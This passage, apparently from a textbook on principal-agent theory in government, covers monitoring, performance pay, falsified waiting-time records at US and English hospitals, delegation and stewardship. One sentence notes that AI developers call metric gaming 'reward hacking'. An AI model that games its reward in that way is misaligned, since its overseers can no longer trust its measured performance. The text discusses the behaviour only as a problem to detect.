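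Monitoring can work even without punishment. Dhaliwal and Hanna, in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2017), studied fingerprint readers in health centres in the Indian state of Karnataka. The state never consistently applied the penalties it had planned, yet attendance rose by about 15% among staff other than doctors. Perhaps they expected penalties to follow, or disliked having an absence on record. Doctors, who were probably the hardest to replace, did not attend more.

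These experiments mostly measured things that leave a physical trace, such as a person's presence, a payment or the thickness of a road. They are weaker evidence about a caseworker's judgment, since a camera on his desk would record the same picture whether he read a medical letter carefully or skimmed it. The inspection condition still applies to him, but to inspect his work the director needs someone competent to reread the file.

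### Watching people who would have worked anyway

Monitoring may also discourage people who would have worked willingly. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Each subordinate had 120 points and decided how many to give to the principal, who received double that number. The principal could either set a minimum or leave the choice free.

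| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when she imposed it | Average given when she did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 17.4 |

Low minimums left the principal worse off, because many subordinates who would have been generous gave less when the principal showed distrust. The highest minimum helped the principal because the amount it guaranteed more than made up for the lost generosity.

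The same thing can happen to the caseworker. If he personally values a correct decision at $m$, careful reading is worth $0.3m$ to him, and he takes care if $0.3m+100p\ge15$. With $m=60$ he is careful without any checks. If checks offend him and $m$ falls to 20, the director has to catch skimming at least 9% of the time to keep him careful. If she catches it only 5% of the time, he starts to skim, and she would have done better not to check at all. At 10% he is careful again, although less happy.

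Later evidence suggests that this effect is often small. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment on 476 people, using the two lower minimums, and mostly found weaker effects than Falk and Kosfeld had. In *Monitoring and Pay*, another laboratory study, some employees returned good treatment with extra effort, but employers who relied on this did not profit. Duflo and Hanna found no sign that the cameras had made the Udaipur teachers lazier in class. When the schools were open, monitored teachers were as likely to be teaching as unmonitored ones.

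People probably also differ in how they react to monitoring. *Monitoring Motivation and Management* describes an experiment that varied how closely a firm monitored employees doing their normal jobs. Some shirked more when monitored less, but many did not change their behaviour. A director would like to check only the first group. She may not know who they are, but the Paraguayan experiment suggests that her supervisors might.

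### Superiors who do not look

Schillemans and Busuioc argue in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* that research often finds agencies volunteering more information than the rules require, while the bodies that are supposed to question them take little interest. They call this "forum drift", a forum being whoever has the job of hearing an account and judging it. It is a problem for principal-agent theory, which predicts that subordinates will evade questions and superiors will ask them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* similarly argues that reporting, debate and consequences need not go together. An office can therefore send its minister longer reports every year without anyone reading them or acting on them.

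A defender of the theory can reply that superiors respond to incentives too. The Udaipur health officers answered to the state government. Enforcing the rules would have angered the nurses, and the officers apparently suffered little for not enforcing them. McCubbins and Schwartz would add that a superior who seems inattentive may be waiting for someone to raise an alarm. Congressional oversight also seems to have a significant effect on what agencies do, as Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State*.

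These replies explain why superiors fail to act, but they don't make the remedy work. If the health officers had little reason to dock a nurse's pay, a better stamping machine would only have given them more accurate records of the absences they excused. Someone above them would have had to question the exemptions, and that person would also have needed a reason to do it.

Duflo and Hanna's cameras avoided much of this difficulty because a formula set pay based on the photographs, so no local official had to decide whether to punish a neighbour. A formula is harder to apply to nurses, who have to leave their posts to vaccinate children. The administration will punish nurses for doing their jobs unless it exempts such absences, and exemptions require somebody who is willing to refuse false claims.

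## Rewards, penalties and performance targets

The camera formula worked for the teachers partly because the charity mostly needed them to turn up. A caseworker has to be both quick and accurate. The director can count the files he closes each day, but she learns of his mistakes months later, if at all.

### What a reward for speed does to accuracy

The caseworker described earlier can skim ten files a day and get six right, or read seven carefully and get 6.3 right. If he works a full day either way and values each correct decision at 50 for his own reasons, careful reading is worth 315 a day to him and skimming is worth 300. On a fixed salary, he therefore reads carefully.

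The director now offers a bonus $b$ for every closed file. Skimming closes three more files, so he switches to it when

$$3b>315-300,\quad\text{that is, when } b>5.$$

A bonus of 6 increases the number of closed files by 43%, but it also increases wrong decisions from 0.7 to 4 a day. The director pays 60 a day in bonuses, and the scheme looks very successful in her figures.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong such a reward should be. In their model, the subordinate divides his attention between several tasks, and attention to one can make attention to another more costly. Let $B_1$ be what a little more speed is worth to the director and $B_2$ what a little more accuracy is worth. If she can measure only speed, the best reward for it is

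$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-\dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of accuracy the caseworker gives up for each extra unit of speed. The denominator accounts for risk. The reward should be weaker when the caseworker dislikes risk more (a higher $r$) or when luck affects his measured speed more (a higher $\sigma^2$).

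If luck plays no part, the denominator equals 1 and only the numerator matters. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 10 to the director and a unit of accuracy is worth 20.

| Accuracy lost for each extra unit of speed | Best reward per unit of speed |
|---|---|
| −0.25 (working faster makes him more accurate) | 15 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −5 |

In the fourth row, the director values speed, measures it perfectly and has a caseworker who would respond to a bonus, but she should not offer one. In the last row, she would like to charge him for speed, but he could avoid the charge by leaving finished files in a drawer, so her best option is again to pay nothing for speed.

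A fixed salary gets work done in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly work up to some limit without a bonus. Up to that limit, the caseworker does not mind how he divides his day, so he follows the director's instructions. If both tasks draw equally on his attention, even a tiny bonus for speed makes him put all his time into speed. The result does not hold for someone who would do nothing without a bonus. The case for fixed salaries therefore depends on officials being willing to do some work without one. The evidence on American public employees supports this assumption better than the evidence on absent teachers does.

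The director can also protect accuracy by removing competing attractions, for example by forbidding caseworkers to run private businesses during office hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that such bans should be stricter for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesman on commission, because the commission already gives the salesman a reason to concentrate on his work. Or she can split the job, so that one clerk enters claims into the computer and earns a bonus for each, while a caseworker on a fixed salary judges the evidence.

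Their evidence came from business. Managers of fast-food restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. The model attributes the difference to ownership, since a franchisee who neglects the restaurant reduces the value of his own asset. The pattern fits the model well, but the model explains it only after the fact, and people who buy a franchise may differ from those who take a salaried job.

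### Several masters

A single director could decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, but public officials often have several superiors who disagree about such trade-offs. The American Interest gives the example of a police department whose mayor wants less crime while minority groups press the department to avoid racial profiling.

The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1996 that answering to several masters weakens an official's overall incentives, even if each master offers rewards freely. Suppose the minister rewards a caseworker for quick decisions and the appeals tribunal rewards the caseworker for giving full reasons. The tribunal wants the caseworker to worry less about speed, so it excuses delay, which cancels part of the minister's reward. The minister weakens the tribunal's reward in the same way by excusing thin reasons.

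In the simplest version of Dixit's model, $n$ masters together offer the same reward that a single master would offer a subordinate who disliked risk $n$ times as much. If a unit of work is worth $v$ and the risk term for one master is $k$, the combined reward is $v/(1+nk)$. With $v=100$ and $k=1$, it falls from 50 under one master to 33 under two and 17 under five. The masters would do better to agree on a joint scheme, but each would then be tempted to add its own private reward.

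Even principals who want the same thing may each leave auditing to the others. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) argues that this happens because whatever one legislative committee finds out soon leaks to the others. Suppose an audit costs 12 and has a 50% chance of finding information worth 20 to each of two committees. Neither committee orders the audit, because it would pay 12 for an expected benefit of 10, even though the combined expected benefit to both is 20.

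This also explains how better auditing can leave the committees worse off as a group. Suppose audits now cost 4. If each audit has a 72% chance of finding the information, a second audit is just worth its cost to the committee that orders it, so both committees audit. If the chance rises to 73%, one committee prefers to leave the audit to the other, and the chance that anyone finds the information falls from 92% to 73%. Gailmard also found conditions under which the committees audit as much as they jointly should. A committee may also investigate for the publicity. The model therefore identifies a risk of having several masters, but it does not establish that legislatures generally neglect oversight.

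*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a scheme that may avoid both problems. Monitoring depends on results, so the subordinate comes to see his tasks as complementary ways of earning more. The scheme requires his dislike of risk to fall fast enough as he gets richer, which a director would find hard to check.

### Paying tax collectors by results

Property tax collection in Punjab, Pakistan, is a good test of strong rewards because researchers could measure the property themselves. The tax follows a formula based on size, location and use. Each area, or "circle", has an inspector, a clerk and a constable, who keep the records by hand. They can lower an owner's tax by recording a shop as a home or a rented house as owner-occupied. The tax on a rented house is ten times that on an owner-occupied one.

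In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken randomly assigned the province's 482 circles to one of three bonus schemes or to a comparison group. Under the simplest scheme, the three officials shared between 20% and 40% of all revenue above a benchmark based on past collections. Many officials in the bonus circles could at least double their salaries. A second scheme, "revenue plus", adjusted this bonus for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, to address the multitask problem. Under the third, a committee of senior officials ranked the circles and could use its own judgment.

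By the second year, the bonus circles as a whole collected about 10% more than the others. The table gives the effect on tax due for the current year.

| Scheme | Extra current-year revenue | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 16% | Little change in satisfaction or accuracy |
| Revenue plus | 8% | Slightly higher satisfaction |
| Committee's judgment | 4%, which could be chance | Lower opinion of the department's quality |

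The neglect that the multitask model predicts hardly appeared. The revenue-only scheme earned the government a return of 35–51% on its spending, and adding other goals to the bonus mostly diluted it. The committee barely used its freedom and instead drew up a formula with five weighted indicators, giving its director's opinion a weight of 10%.

The harm came through bribes instead. Owners in the bonus circles reported that the going bribe for a property like theirs was 594 rupees (about $6) higher, an increase of roughly a third. They also said bribes were more frequent. Most of them did not pay more tax.

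Revenue and bribes can rise together, as a bargaining example shows. Suppose an owner owes 1,000 in tax and would pay up to 800 to have the debt hidden, since evasion carries some risk for him. The tax team wants at least 300 for its own risk. If they split the difference, the bribe is 550. With a 30% bonus, the team gives up 300 by hiding the debt, so it now wants at least 600, and the bribe rises to 700 while the government still collects nothing.

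Now suppose the property is a large shop on a main road, where hiding the tax is riskier and the team wants at least 600 even without a bonus. The bonus raises this to 900, which is more than the owner will pay, so they make no deal and he pays his 1,000 in tax.

The survey results fit this account. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that the teams had newly assessed or reassessed. These properties were more valuable than average and more often commercial, and their owners paid much more tax but did not report the higher bribes. Khan and colleagues compared the tax rolls with their own measurements and found that the tax on these properties was now about right, so the teams were not simply inventing debts. The evidence on bribes is weaker because it rests on what owners told interviewers, and a higher going rate does not prove that every owner paid it.

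### Letting the best performers choose where to work

Khan, Khwaja and Olken then tried a reward that cost the government no money. In *Making Moves Matter* (2019), they put tax inspectors into groups of about ten. In randomly chosen groups, the department promised to rank inspectors by how much their tax revenue or tax base had grown that year. The top inspector would then choose a posting to any circle in the group, the second would choose from the rest, and so on.

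Inspectors have no reason to lie about their preferences under this system, because each takes the circle he likes best among those left when his turn comes. The strength of the incentive depends on what the other inspectors want. An inspector whose favourite circle is everyone else's last choice will get it however little he does, while one who wants to keep a popular circle has to work for it. About half of the inspectors ranked their current circle first, so for them the scheme was as much a threat of losing that circle as a reward for good work.

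The promise raised revenue by about 5% in the first year. A different set of inspectors joined in the second year and collected about 10% more than the comparison group. That gain was roughly three-quarters as large as the gain from the best bonus scheme. Inspectors who faced the scheme for two years running did no better than those who faced it once. Perhaps they had learned how little their effort could change their place in the ranking, or were discouraged by having to compete again to keep a post they had just won.

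The scheme cost the government nothing, but it may have cost taxpayers money. Khan and colleagues note that circles differ in their opportunities for corruption, among other things, and that a transfer scheme can use the prospect of such future gains to get better work now. Some inspectors may therefore have worked hard to win a circle where they could collect more bribes. Such a scheme also lets the best performers choose where they work, which may not be where the director wants them. The best Punjabi inspectors tended to choose large circles, which suited the tax department, but the best teachers might all choose the easiest schools.

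### Waiting times for American veterans

The Punjab researchers could check revenue against bank receipts, but the US Department of Veterans Affairs relied on dates entered by its own staff to measure waiting times. It wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days of the date they asked for, and it considered waiting times when deciding on awards and salary increases for hospital leaders.

In 2014 the department's Inspector General investigated the Phoenix hospital system after allegations that veterans had died while on secret waiting lists. His interim report that May covered 226 veterans who had sought a first primary care appointment. The hospital had reported that they waited 24 days on average, but he found that they had waited 115. He also found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for primary care but missing from the official list.

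Staff could shorten a recorded wait by entering the first free appointment as the date the veteran wanted. If a veteran telephoned on 1 March asking to come in as soon as possible, and the first free appointment was on 10 June, the computer would then record a wait of zero instead of 101 days. Staff also kept requests on paper printouts, which hid those patients from the official count.

The practice extended beyond Phoenix. In the department's national audit, published in June 2014, 13% of the schedulers interviewed said that someone had instructed them to enter a different date from the one the patient requested. The auditors also concluded that hospitals could not have met the 14-day target with the appointments they had. The problem was therefore partly overload, since schedulers had no way to add doctors and could change a date in seconds.

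Secretary Eric Shinseki resigned at the end of May, and the department dropped the 14-day target from employees' performance plans. In the final report that August, the Inspector General described patients harmed by delays but said he could not conclusively establish that delays had caused deaths.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals faced similar targets in the early 2000s, with heavier penalties. The government published ratings of every hospital, and chief executives who missed important targets risked losing their jobs. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton, Whitnall and Windmeijer, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such penalties. Long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland.

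Some of the figures were false. In 2001 Britain's National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Ambulance services were supposed to reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reported that some services recorded a suspiciously large number of responses just under that limit.

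English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated that this target cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected and lowered their death rate by 14%. It also led doctors to admit more people, which was expensive. The fall in deaths is hard to explain if hospitals were only falsifying their recorded waiting times. However, because every English emergency department had to meet the target, the estimate depends on working out what would have happened without it.

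The English and American hospitals both had strong reasons to falsify records, so incentives alone do not explain the different results. Health spending was rising quickly in England, and the extra money and staff probably helped, because hospitals that could shorten their queues had less need to lie about them.

### Telling improvement from neglect and falsification

When a performance figure improves, the work may have improved, staff may have neglected something the target doesn't measure, or they may have reported falsely, and each of these leaves different evidence. Developers of AI systems call a related problem reward hacking.

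| Response | The measured work | The unmeasured work | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Improves | Holds steady or improves | Outside records agree with the figure, and quality has not fallen |
| Neglect | Improves | Gets worse | The figure is accurate, but samples of other work have deteriorated |
| False reporting | May not change at all | May not change at all | Outside records contradict the figure |

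Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office have raised their recorded output from seven files a day to ten. The director calls 100 claimants to ask when they received their decisions and has an expert reread 100 files. If claimants confirm the dates and the error rate is still 10%, the caseworkers have improved. If the dates are right but the error rate has risen to 40%, they have neglected accuracy. If 30 claimants are still waiting for decisions that the computer shows as sent, somebody has falsified the records.

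The director needs to keep the sample secret, as with any inspection, and also check people missing from the official count. An audit limited to Phoenix's official list would have missed the 1,700 veterans who were not on it.

A cluster of results just inside a deadline is weaker evidence that staff altered the times, because they may have hurried to finish. They may also have taken easy cases first and left the hard ones until after the deadline, when further delay no longer affected the figure. To find out, the director would have to compare the recorded times with another source and check what happened to the cases that missed the deadline.

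These responses often occur together, as they did in England. In Punjab, officials raised revenue honestly from some properties and demanded larger bribes from others, but the tax accounts recorded only the revenue.

### Why civil services limit pay and dismissal

Most directors have little freedom to use strong rewards or penalties. Khan and colleagues write that education and length of service often determine civil service pay mechanically, and that promotion frequently depends on seniority. Supervisors in Punjab could threaten to transfer an inspector, but political connections often decided transfers, so the threat had limited effect.

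The multitask result is one good reason to restrict pay bonuses, and the history of tax farming is another. Khan and colleagues note that states from the Roman empire to the French monarchy sold "tax farmers" the right to collect taxes and keep some or all of the proceeds. The collectors were unpopular, and most of the world has since moved to salaried officials.

The main argument for protecting officials from dismissal is that ministers could otherwise punish them for political reasons. The Punjabi transfers illustrate this danger, because power over unprotected staff there often came to serve political purposes.

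Protection against dismissal also weakens legitimate penalties. Suppose a caseworker values his job at 1,000 and skimming a file saves him effort worth 15. If a director can always dismiss him when she catches him, she needs to catch 1.5% of skimmed files to deter him. If appeals save half of the caseworkers who deserve dismissal, she needs to catch 3%. But suppose the same appeals save nine in ten caseworkers whom a minister dismisses for refusing an unlawful order. A caseworker who refuses such an order then expects to lose 100 instead of 1,000, and that protection may well justify the extra inspections.

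That calculation is much less favourable when the director cannot detect poor work or appeals rarely distinguish justified dismissals from unjustified ones. It also leaves out the years a case may take, during which colleagues watch someone who falsified records keep his salary. After the Phoenix scandal, Congress gave the veterans' secretary power to dismiss senior executives quickly, with a shortened appeal. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled part of the appeal procedure unconstitutional because it gave an administrative judge the final decision.

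## Selection, professional norms and discretion

A director who cannot reward good decisions or quickly dismiss people for bad ones can still choose whom to hire and how much discretion to give them. Political scientists usually recommend the ally principle for both choices. A principal should delegate to the subordinate whose aims are closest to her own, and give him more discretion the closer his aims are to hers.

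### How much discretion an ally should get

The overtime example used earlier for unverifiable advice also illustrates the principle. Let $b$ be the number of hours the supervisor always wants beyond the 0 to 100 his team needs. If the director lets him decide, every grant is too high by $b$, so her average squared error is $b^2$. She can reduce the error by capping what he may grant, and the best cap is $100-b$. The table gives her average squared error under each arrangement.

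| Extra hours he always wants | She decides after hearing his report | He decides freely | He decides, up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 4 | 4 (cap of 98) |
| 10 | 308 | 100 | 87 (cap of 90) |
| 25 | 833 | 625 | 417 (cap of 75) |
| 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 833 (cap of 50) |

A supervisor who wants 25 extra hours cannot tell his principal anything she would believe, but he still makes better decisions than she would because he uses what he knows. If he wants 50 extra hours, he always chooses the maximum allowed, so giving him discretion gains her nothing.

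The principle that the closest ally is the best choice has exceptions. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that it can fail for small changes in bias if the need can take only a limited number of values and the supervisor's bias is moderate. They trace this kind of analysis to Holmström (1984).

Hierarchy probably matters more in practice. A minister delegates to an office whose members disagree with one another, and *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* finds that this disagreement is enough to undercut the principle. For instance, an office's decisions might end up halfway between what its director wants and what its caseworkers want. If the minister wants the office to refuse 30% of claims and the caseworkers want to refuse 20%, a director who agrees with the minister gets a refusal rate of 25%. A director who wants to refuse 40%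 gets the 30% that the minister wants.

### Why experts are seldom neutral

The ally principle also assumes that the subordinate already has knowledge, which takes effort to acquire. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked which officials would make that effort. In their model, "zealots" care about policy and "slackers" care only about pay and convenience. Much of what an official learns, such as an agency's procedures and the details of its policies, is worth little in any other job. Pay does not depend on expertise, and outside jobs eventually pay more than the government does.

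Suppose a minister wants spending on benefits to hit its target exactly. Conditions push it either 10 above or 10 below, with equal probability, and only an official who has studied the caseload can tell which is coming. If the minister allows no adjustment, spending misses the target by 10. Suppose she instead lets an expert zealot, who would like spending to be 4 above the target, adjust it by up to 10 either way. When conditions push spending up, he cuts 6, which leaves it 4 too high. When conditions push it down, he would like to add 14 but can add only 10, so spending hits the target. The minister's average miss falls from 10 to 2.

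Learning the caseload takes the official effort worth 13. A zealot misses the spending he wants by an average of 10 without expertise and 2 with it, so expertise gains him 8 a year. He studies if he will stay for two years and gain 16, but not if the job lasts only one. If he has only an even chance of keeping the job for the second year, he expects to gain 12 and does not study. This example leaves out the better-paid job he could take and the chance that his successor would do the studying. A slacker would willingly hit the minister's target if he knew how, but he gains nothing from finding out.

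The minister can therefore have either an expert with an agenda or an obliging official who knows no more than she does. Gailmard and Patty call the first arrangement "politicized competence" and conclude that the only alternative in their model is no competence. Their result also provides another argument for job security, besides the one about political dismissals, because even zealots have little reason to learn without it.

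They do not recommend zealots everywhere. A legislature does better to allow no discretion if the policy involves little uncertainty or if officials' goals differ greatly from its own. Expertise can also fail to develop when almost everyone is a zealot, because each official can leave it to the next one to acquire it. Cameron and colleagues argue that wages and promotion standards can help sort zealots from slackers, but the right policies depend heavily on whether private employers value the expertise.

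The model seems too pessimistic about professional norms. It leaves out officials who like to know their subject thoroughly whatever the policy is, although Downs listed pride in excellent work as a motive. A doctor who advises the benefits office may study difficult conditions because other doctors would think less of her if she didn't. Such people could supply something like the neutral competence that civil service reformers hoped for. Their norms may still conflict with the director's wishes, since a doctor's idea of a thorough assessment could take three times as long as the office can allow.

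### Initiative and control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. If a supervisor proposes a new way to sort incoming claims and the director knows too little to judge it, she will approve it as long as his aims are not too far from hers, so he has real authority over a decision that is formally hers.

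In their model, each of them looks for a good project. Let $E$ be the chance that the director finds the one she likes best, which is worth $B$ to her, and let $e$ be the chance that the supervisor finds his own favourite. His favourite is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ to her on average, so $\alpha$ measures how far she can trust him. If she keeps formal authority, she expects

$$EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B,$$

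less the cost of her own search. The supervisor knows that she will overrule him whenever she is informed. He therefore puts in effort only until its marginal cost equals $(1-E)b$, where $b$ is what his favourite is worth to him. The more she investigates, the less he does.

With a convenient cost of effort, $e$ is simply $1-E$. The table sets $B$ at 100 and leaves out what her own search costs.

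| Chance that she finds her best project | Her benefit if his favourite is worth 90 to her | Her benefit if it is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 50 |
| 25% | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| 75% | 80.6 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

When a supervisor has a subordinate she can trust, a moderate amount of investigation is worse than none, because it discourages him without telling her enough to replace him. Every bit of knowledge helps if she trusts him less. In the inspection models, by contrast, everybody knows in advance what counts as misconduct, and more checking improves behaviour. Here the supervisor's job is to find something new, and more checking makes it more likely that the subordinate's work will be wasted.

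The director could give the subordinate formal authority, so that she cannot overrule him. Say she is informed half the time and her favourite project is worth half as much to him as his own. His chance of finding something then rises from 50% to 75%. If his favourite is worth 90 to her, her expected benefit rises from 72.5 to 80, but if it is worth only 50, her expected benefit falls from 62.5 to 50. This again supports the ally principle and adds a reason for it, because an ally also works harder when he knows that his proposals will go through.

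A principal can encourage initiative without giving up the formal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole mention supervising so many people that she has no time to interfere, and building a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. She can also let subordinates act first and reverse only the decisions that turn out very badly. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she delegate decisions that matter little to her and a great deal to the subordinate, and keep those she understands well from experience.

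A principal who keeps formal authority may also learn less from her subordinates. A supervisor with a pet project may withhold facts that would help her investigate, because she might use them to choose a different one. If their aims are far enough apart, he will tell her more when she can no longer overrule him.

A director can also limit discretion in ways that encourage a subordinate to learn. Ball and Gao (2024) analysed rules that cap a biased subordinate's choices and sometimes also forbid the middle of the range. In the overtime case, a supervisor who wants 10 extra hours and has not looked into his team's needs would grant 60 hours. If the director allows only grants of up to 40 hours or between 75 and 90, the supervisor can no longer choose his best guess, so he has more reason to find out what his team needs. However, the gap also rules out some grants that would have been right.

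### Who applies when the job gets better

These arguments all depend on what kind of person takes the job. Many governments worry that better pay or career prospects will attract people who want the rewards and care little about the public.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this in a Mexican recruitment drive. The researchers randomised the salary announced at each recruitment site and who received job offers. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities. Applicants sat exams designed to measure intellectual ability, personality and motivation.

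Higher salaries attracted abler applicants, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that these applicants were less inclined towards public service. Higher pay also led more people to accept offers, with an elasticity of around 2, so a 10% rise in pay would bring in roughly 20% more workers. Distance and poor conditions in a municipality put people off, but higher pay helped to fill posts in the worse places. The exams are good evidence of ability but weaker evidence of motivation, because applicants who want a well-paid job have a reason to sound public-spirited. They also don't measure how well anybody later did the work.

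A Zambian experiment followed recruits into the job. In 2010 the government created a new civil service post, the community health assistant, and set out to place two assistants in each of 167 remote communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the recruitment posters by district. Some offered a chance to "gain skills and boost your career", while others read, "Want to serve your community?" Once hired, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year. By the end of the training, the two groups had similar views of the career benefits. Later differences in their work should therefore reflect who had applied rather than what they expected to gain.

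The career poster did attract applicants who were, on average, more talented and less concerned for others. But the most talented applicants cared about others just as much under either poster, because able people can get better jobs elsewhere. Say the community poster makes the job's prospects worth 20, the career poster makes them worth 35, and nobody values serving the community at more than 40. Someone who could earn 50 elsewhere applies under the community poster only if they value service at 30 or more. Under the career poster, 15 is enough, so less dedicated people of the same ability apply. The ablest applicants could earn 60 elsewhere under the community poster and 75 under the career poster, so in both cases they must value service at the maximum of 40.

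Selection panels valued talent highly, so they hired mostly from the top of each pool. The career recruits made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25%. If the panels had chosen at random, they might well have hired more talented but somewhat less dedicated workers.

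Promotions were rare. By 2019, ministry records showed that five of the original 307 assistants had applied for higher training, and three had gained places and study leave. In a 2021 critique, James Wintrup used the study to argue that randomised trials can do harm. Ashraf and colleagues replied that the critique rested on misunderstandings.

Despite these results, rewards can sometimes drive away dedicated people. Ashraf and colleagues cite a study by Erika Deserranno in which the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates. The job, at a charity, combined selling goods with promoting health, and candidates may have taken high earnings as a sign that it was mostly selling.

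### What officials do with more freedom

There is less evidence on discretion after hiring. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger combined independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 Nigerian public projects with a survey of how the responsible civil service organisations managed their staff. Completion rates were 18% higher where autonomy was one standard deviation higher, and 14% lower where incentives and monitoring were one standard deviation stronger.

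The result about monitoring is surprising after the experiments described earlier, but nobody assigned these management practices at random. Superiors may have monitored organisations that were already failing and left capable ones alone. Rasul and Rogger compared similar projects in different organisations, which helps but cannot rule this out. The correlation could also reflect a real effect, because a monitoring system that rewards tidy paperwork could slow construction.

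*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that avoids this difficulty. It involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, who bought ordinary supplies such as paper for government offices. The officers needed approval for their purchases from monitors at a government accounts office, some of whom delayed it until the end of the financial year. The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy, including cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. Other officers could earn bonuses for getting good value.

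Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality, while performance pay did little on average. Autonomy helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals, presumably because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. Performance pay worked better where the monitor didn't delay, since officers can respond to it only if they control the prices they pay.

This supports Aghion and Tirole's warning about interference, but it does not show that the officers were especially honest. The monitors were subordinates too, and some evidently did more damage than the people they were watching. Paper prices are also easy to compare. A director who gave caseworkers similar freedom over disability claims would find it much harder to tell how they had used it.

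### Whether the theory breeds the distrust it assumes

Some critics think that principal-agent theory creates the self-interested behaviour it predicts. In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson described a "steward", someone who gets more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving himself. A steward does excellent work for a principal who trusts him, but if she controls him as if he were self-interested, he becomes frustrated and may start to behave that way. However, a principal who trusts someone self-interested risks being exploited.

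Dan Honig applies a similar argument to government. In *Mission Driven Bureaucrats* (2024), he argues that many officials want to do good work, and that managing them for compliance discourages them or drives them out, while supportive managers attract and develop such people. Management style could affect who stays more than it affects any one person's effort. In a hypothetical office where half of all new recruits are dedicated, light control gives everyone a 5% chance of leaving each year, and half of the staff are dedicated in the long run. Under tight control, 20% of dedicated staff leave each year while the others still leave at 5%, so the dedicated share settles at 20%. A visitor to the tightly controlled office might conclude that the controls were justified, because four in five people there would need watching.

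Defenders of the theory can answer part of this criticism well. Aghion and Tirole's equations imply that a trusted subordinate should be given freedom, and the ally principle implies that a director should leave a steward largely alone. Stewardship theory is then a claim about how many officials are trustworthy and a claim that control makes them less so. The laboratory experiments described earlier give only modest support to the second claim.

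The stewardship account is also little help to a director who cannot tell which of her staff are stewards. If she relaxes the controls on everyone, some of them might skip work, as the Indian absence surveys suggest.

The critics make a stronger case about where control works badly. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), which drew on case studies and more than 14,000 aid projects, Honig argued that field staff's own judgment matters most when conditions are unpredictable and outsiders cannot easily verify the results. Tight control from headquarters works better for tasks such as road building. Aid agencies did not choose their degree of control at random, so the evidence is again partly correlational, but it fits the multitask model. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about work like the caseworker's, where a director who relaxes control cannot easily find out whether she was right.

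### When accountability makes an ally worse

A subordinate who wants exactly what his superior wants may still serve her badly if she cannot tell that he shares her goals. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, give the example of a US Secretary of Transportation who must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in all new cars. The rule has an even chance of being worthwhile, and the Secretary knows whether it is, but the President does not. The Secretary is equally likely to be public-spirited or captured by the car industry, and a captured Secretary always decides against the rule.

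If a public-spirited Secretary always did the right thing, decisions would be right 75% of the time. But the President would also learn from each decision that a Secretary who imposes the rule must be public-spirited, while one who rejects it is captured with probability two-thirds. A public-spirited Secretary who cares enough about keeping her job will therefore impose the rule even when she knows it is a mistake. Everyone is then acting rationally, but decisions are right only 50% of the time.

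A subordinate may also hide doubts about his competence. Suppose a rule is the right choice 60% of the time. Experts always know the answer, while ordinary officials receive evidence that is right 75% of the time. If everyone acted honestly, experts would choose the rule in 60% of cases and ordinary officials in 55%, so choosing it would make an official look slightly more expert. Some ordinary officials will therefore choose it even when their evidence points the other way. Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering, and warn that a president may hear his own opinions repeated as expert advice. The incentive in this example is weak, because choosing the rule rather than the alternative raises an official's apparent chance of being an expert only from 47% to 52%, so it would matter mainly to someone whose job was at risk.

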